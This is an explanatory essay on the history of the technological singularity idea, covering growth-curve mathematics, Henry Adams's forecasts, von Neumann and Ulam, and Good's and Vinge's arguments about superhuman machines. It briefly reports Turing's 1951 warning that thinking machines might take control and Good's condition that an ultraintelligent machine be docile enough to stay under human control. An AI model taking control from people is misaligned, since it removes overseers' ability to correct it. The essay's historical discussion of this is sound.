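# The technological singularity: where the idea came from, and the dispute over when the acceleration ends or ended

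## What it means for an acceleration to end

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which accelerating technological change breaks with all earlier history. Since 1983 most writers have tied it to machines more intelligent than people. It builds on an older idea that technology changes ever faster but cannot keep accelerating for ever. Writers who hold this view mostly argue about when the acceleration ends. Some expect it to end within the next few decades, in superhuman machines or in a plateau. Others think it ended, largely unnoticed, in 1918, in 1945 or around 1960.

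Writers who disagree about when the acceleration ends disagree about the facts, but they also mean different things by "the end". The word "singularity" adds to the confusion. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, two of which are nearly opposite. In one, the rate of progress goes to infinity, and in the other, the singularity is the moment when change stops speeding up and begins to slow.

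### A passage that gets faster

The musical term *accelerando* implies that the speeding up will end. Merriam-Webster's *accelerando* entry defines it as a direction to play "gradually faster", and Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *accelerando* entry defines the noun as a part of a piece that gradually increases in speed. That part has a first and last bar, and there is also a physical limit to how fast players can move their fingers. Afterwards, they can hold the new tempo, slow down again, or stop because the piece is over. Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *2312* uses the word for a period of future history. According to the review in Slate (2012), a "Ritard", or slowing, follows his "Accelerando" of 2160 to 2220.

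The comparison becomes exact if each doubling of a growing quantity counts as one beat. An economy that produces 100 units one year and 103 the next is growing at 3% a year. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* calculates that an economy growing at this rate doubles about every 23 years, so the beat is steady.

In an accelerando, the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A growth rate can also be high but steady. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, uses the example of computers, whose speed and capacity doubled about every 18 months for roughly fifty years. That is growth of 60% a year, and the 33 doublings add up to a ten-billion-fold gain. On these figures, the growth rate was very high but was not rising.

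"Faster" is also used loosely to mean adding more units each year, which causes a good deal of confusion. An economy of 100 units growing at 3% a year adds 3 units in its first year, 3.09 in its second, and 6 a year by the time it has doubled. Its growth accelerates when measured in units, even though the percentage rate stays the same.

### Four curves

Most of the argument uses four curves. In the table, N is the size of whatever is growing, t is the date, and dN/dt is the increase per year.

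| Curve | Increase per year | Size at date t | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dN/dt = a | N = N₀ + at | keeps getting longer |
| Exponential | dN/dt = rN | N = N₀e^(rt) | constant: about 0.69/r |
| Hyperbolic | dN/dt = kN² | N = 1/(k(T − t)) | half the time left before T |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) | N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | nearly constant at first, then longer; no doubling after N = K/2 |

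Here a, r and k are constants, and N₀ is the starting size. T is the date when the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. K is the ceiling of the logistic curve, and t₀ is the date when the curve reaches half that ceiling.

In the first three curves, the yearly increase is a constant times the quantity N raised to some power. The power is 0 for the straight line, 1 for the exponential and 2 for the hyperbola. Sandberg's review shows that N reaches infinity on a definite date if the power is above 1, but stays finite at every date if the power is 1 or less.

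Sandberg summarises a model by the economist Michael Kremer that explains why human population might grow at a rate proportional to its own square. In the model, people multiply until they are living at bare subsistence, so their numbers can rise only as fast as technology allows. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas. The percentage growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to the population. The yearly increase is that rate multiplied by the population, so it is proportional to the population squared.

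The logistic curve describes growth towards a limit. Sandberg illustrates it with knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find. When the growing quantity is at 1% of that limit, its growth rate is 99% of what a pure exponential would give, and no historical record is good enough to show the difference. In the comments on Patrick Nielsen Hayden's *Awaiting the owl* (2010), a blog post about the singularity, the physicist Chad Orzel made the point that the early stages offer no real hint that the curve will level off.

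### Doublings that crowd together

The hyperbola is the least familiar of the four and the most important here. The essay *1960* (2019), on psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, gives a simplified example. A population of 100 million in AD 1 takes about 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million in AD 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875.

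If the pattern continues, the population reaches 3.2 billion in 1937 and 6.4 billion in late 1968 (actual world population passed those marks around 1960 and 2005). The next doubling takes under 16 years, the one after that under eight, and the twentieth about 17 hours. The doubling times in years are 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 and so on, and their sum never passes 2,000 no matter how many are added. Infinitely many doublings therefore occur before the year 2000. The formula N = 200 billion/(2000 − t) matches the population at each of these doublings.

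Heinz von Foerster's curve for world population, published in 1960, runs to infinity in November 2026. At each point on the curve, the next doubling takes half the time that remains before that date. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

If the doubling time instead stays fixed from 1875 at 125 years, the length of the latest doubling, growth from then on is exponential. The population reaches 3.2 billion in 2000 and 6.4 billion in 2125, but it never becomes infinite. A shorter fixed doubling time would make the numbers larger without changing that. The computer scientist Toby Walsh draws the same contrast in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) with two formulas. 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite when t reaches 1, while 2^t is finite at every t. Walsh observes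 that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

Another reason an exponential is a poor source of dates is that any stretch of the curve, suitably rescaled, looks like any other, as Bruce Cohen, another commenter on *Awaiting the owl*, noted. The sharp bend that people see in a chart of exponential growth depends on where the chart stops, and it moves if the chart is redrawn fifty years later. Getting a date from an exponential trend therefore requires an outside threshold, such as the power of a human brain. Such thresholds can be real. Peter Erwin replied to Cohen that human lives have a fixed length, so it matters when a century's worth of change begins to fit inside one generation.

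Walsh's second objection is that whether something grows exponentially or linearly can depend on how one chooses to measure it. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up stands for a multiplication. Walsh was writing about machine intelligence, but the problem is at least as bad for "technology" or "change", which, unlike population, have no agreed unit.

### Three things called the end

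A date for the end of the acceleration can refer to the year when the formula reaches infinity, the inflection point of an S-curve, or the year when a growth rate stopped rising.

Hardly anyone believes the infinity would actually occur. Sandberg compares it to the infinities in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying without discrediting it elsewhere. On that reading, growth must leave the curve before T, possibly long before. In the example with 100 million people, the doubling that begins in 1968 would have to finish in under 16 years. Slate Star Codex assumes a population can double at most once per generation, even in paradise, so a real population would have had to fall below that curve about thirty years before the curve reached infinity.

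The inflection point is where the yearly increase is largest, and progress continues after it at a slower rate. The science fiction writer Terry Bisson describes this pattern when he says that the curve of modern invention "has already formed its S" and is flattening towards the top, though he gives no exact year. Korotayev (2018) combines the two readings in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He calculates a singularity point from a hyperbolic formula, then argues that it more probably marks an inflection, followed by a long slowdown.

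The peak of a growth rate can be dated without a formula, by finding the highest rate in a series. *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth*, by the economist Robert Gordon, tracks US total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and economists' usual stand-in for technical progress. It reports that productivity growth sped up from the late 19th century to a peak in 1928–50 and then slowed. In principle, an acceleration could also end with the growth rate levelling off and staying constant, even for centuries.

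One series can give a different year for each of the three. The following figures are invented:

| Year | Index | Increase over 20 years | Growth over 20 years | Hyperbola fitted to years 0–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| 20 | 120 | 20 | 20% | 120 |
| 40 | 150 | 30 | 25% | 150 |
| 60 | 200 | 50 | 33% | 200 |
| 80 | 260 | 60 | 30% | 300 |
| 100 | 330 | 70 | 27% | 600 |
| 120 | 380 | 50 | 15% | infinite |
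| 140 | 410 | 30 | 8% | – |

The growth rate stops rising around year 60. The largest increase falls between years 80 and 100, so the inflection point is at about year 90. The hyperbola, N = 12,000/(120 − t), reaches infinity in year 120. It fits all four data points available in year 60 perfectly, so an analyst then has no reason yet to doubt it. By year 100 the growth rate has been falling for forty years, but an analyst can still truthfully report that the index has just made its largest gain so far.

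The growth rate always peaks before the inflection, the point at which yearly gains are largest. The index is still rising when its growth rate peaks, and the same percentage of a larger index is a larger gain. People who date the end by percentages will therefore get an earlier year than people who date it by yearly gains, even if they agree on every figure.

Something like this has already happened with world population. Several authors fitted hyperbolas to it and calculated the year it would become infinite. Sandberg notes that the actual population has not followed that curve since 1970. He also cites a revised model that limits how fast humans can reproduce. This limit removes the infinity and puts an inflection point at 2000.

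The rival dates for technology divide along the same lines. The earliest comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution and declares it "over by the close of 1918". Gordon's productivity peak supports a date near 1945, as does Fabius Maximus' blog post *Good news* (2016), which puts the end of the industrial revolution between 1918 and 1945. According to Slate Star Codex, the doubling time of the world economy mostly shrank for thousands of years, then stopped shrinking around 1960. The dates from the 2020s to the 2050s are extrapolations. One is von Foerster's 13 November 2026, for which *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a margin of five and a half years either way. Others are the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2045 and Gerald Hawkins' 2053, which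 Hawkins derived from five data points.

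## From Henry Adams to von Neumann, 1904 to 1958

Attempts to calculate the year the acceleration would end go back at least to the American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918). Young (2001), in *Henry Adams*, ranks him among the finest American historians, possibly the greatest, but finds some of his late essays on science "difficult and perplexing". In 1904 Adams proposed a law under which the power available to people kept doubling, and he predicted that the human mind would soon have to change to cope. In 1909 he calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 if one of his assumptions was off by a century.

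### Coal, steamships and the mind

Adams chose coal as his measure of social progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (Standard Ebooks edition), he estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Some of this increase came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase in power, so Adams's figures imply that the tonnage rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling about every 14 or 15 years.

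Adams then applied the ten-year rule to ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could, for a small sum, cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each decade before 1905 gives 15,000 in 1895, 7,500 in 1885 and, after seven halvings, 234 in 1835. Adams thought this accurate enough for his purposes. But he gave no horsepower figure for any actual ship of 1835, so the 234 can't count as evidence for the rule he used to calculate it.

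Doubling every ten years is steady growth of 7.2% a year, but under Adams's law the rate itself should rise. To show that it had, he needed to compare it with growth in earlier centuries, for which he had no coal figures. He suggested that power might have doubled every 50 years in the 18th century, or perhaps every 25, and he carried the same pace back to 1400. He added that the choice mattered little until people accepted the acceleration itself, but over four centuries, doubling every 50 years multiplies a quantity by 256, while doubling every 25 years multiplies it by 65,536. Adams also offered a different rule, in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's, and remarked that "any other formula would do as well".

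His other evidence is harder to dismiss. By the age of six he had seen the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph, all of which people had thought impossible. The number of people working on new sources of power had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. He also cited radium, which gave off energy with no visible fuel.

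Adams recalled that fifty years earlier, scientists had taken for granted that the acceleration could not last. Two generations had agreed with the economist John Stuart Mill that a "stationary period" would follow the explosion of new power, because they assumed that the supply of power was limited. Radium led Adams to believe that it was inexhaustible. He thought the limit was human understanding. In his view, the average mind could no longer follow science in 1900, and if science went on doubling its complexities every ten years, even mathematics would soon fail.

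Adams compared the ways the acceleration might end to a comet swinging round the sun onto a new path, a meteor burning up in the atmosphere, an explosion that settles quickly, and a plant reaching its limit of growth. The plant's growth follows an S-curve. Adams did not choose between these endings, but concluded that if the movement of the past seven centuries went on for one more generation, it would require "a new social mind". He thought the mind "would need to jump" this time, though it had always managed to react before and nothing yet proved that it would fail.

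Adams also wrote that if progress continued at its rate since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. The 19th century would look as childlike to such a person as the fourth. Later writers on the singularity similarly say that people living before it cannot picture life after it, though the superior minds Adams imagined were human.

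### A date from square roots

Adams's second attempt, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", is dated 1 January 1909. He fell ill before he could publish it, and his brother Brooks included it in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* in 1919, the year after Adams died. By then, the first date Adams had predicted in the essay had passed.

The title comes from physical chemistry. Ice turns to water and water to steam at definite points, which depend on temperature and pressure. Adams treated human thought as a single substance that changes phase in the same way. He replaced pressure with attraction, the pull that nature's forces exert on the mind, and temperature with acceleration. He kept the third variable, volume.

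Adams next needed a change of phase that nobody would dispute, and he chose the one from medieval to modern thought, which had happened sometime between 1500 and 1700. He dated the start of what he called the Mechanical Phase to 1600, the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He put everything earlier, back to the origin of human thought, into a single Religious Phase. He ended the Mechanical Phase at 1900, because radium and the new theory of electricity had just made the older physics look inadequate.

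Adams again connected the phases by the law of squares, so the average motion of each phase is the square of that of the phase before. He illustrated this with the numbers 6, 36 and 1,296, and assigned 1,296 to the years 1600 to 1900. The next number in the series is about 1.7 million, which he described as equivalent to a straight line to infinity.

To get dates, he applied the rule in reverse to the lengths of the phases, so that the length of each phase is the square root of the length of the one before.

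| Phase | If the Mechanical Phase ended in 1900 | If it ends in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 years, to 1600 | 160,000 years, to 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | about 17.5 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | about 4 years, to 1921 | about 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Adams named the Ethereal Phase after the ether, an invisible medium that physicists of the time believed carried light. He expected that during this phase thought would deal only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics. At the end of the phase, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities".

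Adams called the effect of the extra century negligible. It lengthens the last phase by only a few months, but it moves the end of that phase by 104 years.

### Why the arithmetic proves nothing

Adams's forecast depends mostly on his choice of 1900 as the end of the Mechanical Phase, because any Mechanical Phase of roughly 200 to 400 years gives two further phases that together last between 18 and 25 years. Adams noted that a physicist might prefer to end the Mechanical Phase in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use. With that date, the rule puts the end of the Ethereal Phase in 1890, nearly twenty years before he wrote the essay.

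The number of phases was just as unsettled. Adams took the idea of dividing the history of thought into stages from the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had divided it at different points. Adams admitted that many historians would have counted the change from belief in many gods to belief in one, around the year 500, as a phase boundary. He left it out, arguing that it had changed the speed of thought but not its direction.

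A deeper fault is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months. The square root of 3,600 is 60, and 60 months is five years, not seventeen. The same rule, with the same starting point, gives these results:

| Unit of time | Electric Phase | Ends in | Ethereal Phase | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 1905 | 8 months | 1905 |
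| Years | 17 years | 1917 | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 1955 | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 2073 | 132 years | 2205 |

Nothing in history favours the year over the month or the decade, so the rule can produce almost any date.

The rule doesn't bring the series to an end either. A hyperbola has a final date because doubling times that keep halving add up to a finite total. Taking repeated square roots instead gives phases of about two years, 1.4 and 1.2 after the four-year phase, with lengths that approach one year but never fall below it. The phases would therefore go on for ever at a rate of almost one a year. Adams's series ended in 1921 only because he had run out of phases to name.

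Above all, Adams did not base his calculation on measurements. The numbers 6, 36 and 1,296 don't represent any quantity that could be looked up, and he did not use the coal figures of 1904. He left physicists to assign real values, and to try new ones if the results didn't match the facts.

How much of this Henry Adams believed is uncertain. In the essay he says he is guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing". Brooks Adams wrote that his brother loved paradox and liked to startle his guests, but was intensely serious about his philosophy of history. Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, considers the essay a failure because the scientific apparatus hides the metaphors, and readers simply conclude that Adams abused science to reach wrong conclusions.

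### The comet and the two endings

Adams also made a second, less famous forecast in the essay, based on the comet of 1843. The comet fell almost straight towards the sun, gaining speed. Within twelve hours it had swung round the sun, passing its closest point at about 350 miles a second, and started back the way it came. Adams laid the curve of human thought from 1600 to 1900 over the comet's path. The match implied that humanity had already passed the equivalent of the comet's closest point and was on the way out. Even so, he wrote, the rate of movement would not "sensibly relax" for another fifty years.

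Fifty years from 1909 is 1959, close to the date some later writers have taken from economic records. The agreement is a coincidence, since Adams did not show how he arrived at fifty years. He also rejected the comparison with a comet, because the comet sped up far too slowly. He claimed that, by any standard known to science, the force at society's command had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or ten doublings. But the comparison does illustrate a sound idea, that the rate of change can peak decades before anyone can notice.

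Adams saw two possible outcomes once thought had reached its limit. One was an indefinitely long stationary period of the kind Mill had foreseen, in which the current of thought "would merely cease to flow". Alternatively, if people went on releasing the forces of nature until they controlled them on a cosmic scale, the result might be as surprising as the change of a worm into a butterfly.

Those two endings, a plateau and a transformation, are still the main ones proposed. Hatch looked through popular magazines from 1893 and 1900 and found a few other writers with ideas similar to Adams's about the acceleration. In June 1900 the inventor Nikola Tesla proposed treating humanity as a moving mass, whose energy is half the mass times the square of its velocity. He suggested raising that energy through health, education and better use of the sun's power. F. W. Clarke, chief chemist of the US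 Geological Survey, wrote that the 19th century had done more for mankind's material advancement than all earlier ages combined.

Adams expected the acceleration to reach a limit soon, whereas Tesla saw no practical limit ahead and Clarke called the opportunity for advance infinite. In November 1900, after long visits to the dynamos at the Paris Exposition, Adams told a friend that the period from 1900 to 1930 would "break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up its speed. He seems to have been the first to treat the end of the acceleration as a date one might calculate from the pace of earlier change. His phases, each shorter than the last, also resemble later lists of milestones that get closer together toward the present.

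### After the bomb

In 1904, with radium in mind, Adams wrote of power leaping "from every atom". He also joked that bombs, meaning the kind people threw at officials, would double in force and number every ten years. The atomic bombs of August 1945 made such passages look prophetic, and some later writers counted the atomic bomb as a singularity that has already happened.

It also raised the standing of people who wrote about the future for a living. *The Triumph of Prophecy* (Berger 1976) describes how the public came to see pulp science fiction writers as prophets whom events had proved right. Some moved into popular science or took part in seminars on social and technological change funded by governments and universities.

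Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) revived Adams's law in a popular history of the United States. *Faster, Faster* quoted the law at length and argued that the half-century since had borne it out. Allen noted that in the late 1930s many economists had decided that the United States had a "mature economy". In his judgement, a technological revolution followed that was comparable to the one steam had brought, and far more rapid. He thought the advances of 1935 to 1950 were only a preliminary phase.

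He had plenty of examples. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in under five years, when the work might otherwise have taken a generation. In 1935 only experimental flights crossed the oceans, but about twelve years later travellers to Europe routinely chose between plane and ship. More than half of what the Corning Glass Works sold in 1950 had not been on the market ten years before. The number of engineers in the United States grew from about 40,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 1950, and employers still could not find enough.

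These examples show that a great deal changed in fifteen years, but they are weaker evidence that change was speeding up. Much of Allen's story is about the spread of existing machines. He wrote that few of the appliances Americans bought after the war were new in principle, and that prosperity put them into wide use. The share of farms with electricity rose from about 10% in 1935 to more than 85% in 1950, but that rise could not continue for long, because a share cannot pass 100%.

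Because of the war, the record up to 1950 is also not enough to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a wartime burst. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, but it took wartime money and urgency to turn it into a drug available in large amounts. A crash programme like this brings results forward, which can make one decade look exceptionally fast and leave the next with fewer half-finished ideas to draw on. Allen mentioned a related worry, that government projects might be diverting scientists from basic research.

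Allen also gave no reason why change should keep getting faster. The American sociologist William F. Ogburn had offered one in the 1920s. He argued that new inventions combine old ones, so the more inventions a society has, the more combinations it can try. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he concluded that inventions tend to accumulate exponentially.

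The argument from combinations could support growth faster than exponential. Ten inventions form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of all pairs yielded something new each year, the yearly increase would be roughly proportional to the square of the stock, and growth would be hyperbolic. Growth would be exponential only if the share of useful pairs shrank as the stock grew. Without a measurement of that share, the argument explains why invention might speed up but does not establish whether growth would become infinite at a finite date.

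Ogburn is better known for the other half of his theory, "cultural lag", which holds that laws, customs and institutions adjust to new technology only after a delay. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that critics attacked the concept as subjective, and that it briefly revived when atomic power arrived. In October 1950 a columnist in The Harvard Crimson (1950) complained about two scientists who were publicly debating how soon a hydrogen-cobalt bomb could wipe out the human race. One of them had put the price at $40 billion. The columnist objected that neither had asked whether people would be clever enough not to use it, and he called this a good example of cultural lag.

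### Von Neumann's finite earth

The mathematician John von Neumann stated the same worry more exactly. Born in Budapest in 1903, he had worked on game theory, electronic computers and the hydrogen bomb, and in 1955 he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. That June, in his article *Can We Survive Technology?* in the business magazine *Fortune*, he asked why technical progress had become so much more dangerous than before (von Neumann, 1955).

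Von Neumann's answer starts from three things that the industrial revolution had supplied at every stage: cheaper energy, easier control of processes, and faster communication. Each made the others more effective, and together they sped up every large operation in trade, politics and war. He argued that people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things, over a wider area, in the same amount of time as before, because human reactions and habits set the pace of most activities.

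From the mid-18th century to the early 20th, expansion into new territory and larger political units absorbed the tensions that technology created. The size of the earth limits such expansion, and von Neumann believed that the world had reached that limit or was very close to it. He saw the crisis clearly in the 1940s and traced parts of it back to 1914.

Von Neumann's plainest example was war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small to defend themselves, and only Russia could survive a major defeat without collapsing. He expected that nuclear weapons would soon make existing nations as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

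Von Neumann stated that "technological evolution is still accelerating." In his view, the world had run out of room to absorb technical progress, which he called the safety factor, but progress itself had not reached a limit. Adams expected the acceleration to outrun the human mind, while von Neumann expected it to outrun political geography. Von Neumann's argument also assumes that humans will continue to set the pace, a premise that later writers on superhuman machines dropped.

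He looked ahead only as far as 1980 and declined to say when or how the crisis would end. Some of what he expected has not happened. He thought energy might be as free as "unmetered air" within a few decades, and that governments would probably begin to control the climate, for instance by spreading dark material on polar ice to melt it. His observation that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit has held up better.

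Von Neumann rejected a ban on dangerous technologies as a remedy. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Only a world authority could enforce a ban, and by the time one existed, the world would already have solved the underlying political problem. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He recommended a long series of small, correct decisions, and took some comfort in humanity having come through similar tests before.

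Von Neumann's essay treats computers as one technology among several, useful for calculation, planning and the control of factories. In a short talk on atomic defence, he said that their overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which comes to about a thousandfold in ten years. Adams had claimed the same gain for the whole of the 19th century, but the two figures measure different things, and a new technology that starts from almost nothing can easily keep doubling for a while. Von Neumann did not base his argument about the coming crisis on the growth of computing, even though it was a clear example of explosive growth in a field he had helped to create.

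### One conversation

Von Neumann died on 8 February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) then published a long memoir of his life and work, *John von Neumann*. Von Neumann is supposed to have founded the idea of the singularity because of one sentence in it. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it makes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

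Ulam's sentence about the singularity is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He does not date the conversation. He had known von Neumann for 25 years, so it could have taken place before the war, the atomic bomb and the electronic computer, or in the last months of von Neumann's life. He also does not say which of them used the word "singularity". Just before this sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann as saying that humanity might one day lose interest in science, but the sentence itself has no quotation marks and reads as a summary.

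Ulam also wrote it after his friend's death. Letters between Robert Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) survive in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor and Oppenheimer was director. Ulam sent Oppenheimer a draft on 30 December 1957 and apologised for writing it in haste to meet a deadline. That draft already contains the sentence in its final wording. Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word".

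Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians and may have meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. For functions of complex numbers, an essential singularity is a point where the function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any surrounding region, however small. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0, which grows without limit as z approaches zero from the positive side and shrinks to zero from the negative side. The hyperbola that fits population growth has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, where the quantity becomes infinite. In the technical sense, Ulam's phrase describes a point near which anything might happen, including infinite growth. He may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

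The technical reading has some support on the next page, where Ulam writes that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first defined, but it cannot pass through a singular point. On that reading, a singularity in history would be the point where forecasts based on the past fail.

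Von Neumann's forecasts had a mixed record. Ulam found most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's view of historical events was too exclusively rational, possibly because of game theory's influence. The conversation Ulam remembered is bleaker than anything in the *Fortune* essay, where von Neumann never uses the word "singularity" and expects the human species to muddle through.

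Ulam's sentence does not mention machine intelligence. A few pages later he describes von Neumann's computing machines, unfinished theory of automata and interest in the nervous system, but connects none of them with the singularity. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge later tied the idea of a break in history to machines more intelligent than people.

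## How the singularity came to mean superhuman machines

In Ulam's memoir, the singularity has no cause beyond the general acceleration of technology. Between 1959 and 1993 two mathematicians, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, proposed a more specific cause, in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves and the machine takes over the work of invention. Forecasters could then predict a break in history without measuring how fast technology had advanced in earlier centuries. Around 2000 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil linked the idea of superhuman machines back to a growth curve, and his date for the singularity, 2045, became the best known.

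### Good's argument

Good was a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and might take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good described a self-feeding sequence of machines in 1959, but the version most often quoted is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

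Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good added the condition, which many quotations omit, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

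Good's argument is fairly secure for the first redesign. If the machine is the best that human designers can manage, a better designer should be able to improve on it. The same reasoning applies to each successor. But Good's premises leave open how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and the outcome depends on both. The table uses invented figures for a sequence whose first redesign takes a year.

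| Gain in each generation | Time each generation takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 months | Exponential growth, to 58 times the starting level after ten years |
| 50% | 12 months, then 8, then 5.3, falling as the designers improve | Infinite after three years |
| 50% | Falls in the same way, but never below one month | Exponential in the end, at about 130-fold a year |
| 50%, then 25%, then 12.5% and so on | Any | Never more than 2.4 times the starting level |

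All four sequences satisfy Good's premises, since every machine designs a better one, but only the second produces a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows mathematically that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Building factories and running experiments takes time however clever the designer is, so the third case looks more realistic than the second, though anyone living through it would hardly notice the difference.

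In a chapter of *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published three years before his famous paper, Good (1962) predicted an "explosive" development in science, by which he meant one far faster than any before it. His prediction did not require growth to become infinite. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a little more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

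Good also considered that this might fail because machine intelligence had a ceiling. People would then have to make do with machines that retrieved information, translated languages and wrote uninspired music and poetry, all at great speed. He thought a ceiling was unlikely. In a bracketed note after the chapter, the book's editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them. Each generation of machines would then take longer to develop, or improve less on the last, even if intelligence itself had no limit.

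Good at first guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Neither forecast came true, but his argument doesn't depend on when the machine arrives, or on whether coal output, population or the number of patents had been speeding up or slowing down beforehand.

### Vinge's opaque wall

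Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He first published on it in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*.

In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a point that nobody could see past, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The known laws of physics can't describe the centre of a black hole, and no signal from there can reach anyone outside. Vinge argued that people likewise can't describe a world run by minds superior to theirs. He thought science fiction writers had already run into this problem, because to set a story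 more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. He mentioned this difficulty only in passing, but Vinge later used it to define the singularity.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

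Vinge counted four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. Having several routes made him more confident, though the first three all relied on better computer hardware and could all fail if it didn't arrive.

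Vinge explained the speed of what would follow by comparing it to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, with changes tested in the real world. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as people differ from other animals. He said the change might happen in "the blink of an eye".

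This claim differs from the one Ulam had reported, as Vinge said. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it technology would only produce more riches than people could properly absorb. In the 2001 interview he agreed with von Neumann that the future would become unknowable. Von Neumann's reason was that technology would become too advanced to follow, while Vinge thought it would create something smarter than its makers.

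### How an invention changed the date

Vinge still used a curve to estimate when the invention would arrive. He relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on guesses about how much more it had to improve to match a brain. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants estimated that hardware would be as powerful as a brain in ten to forty years. That range, 2002 to 2032, is nearly the same as Vinge's.

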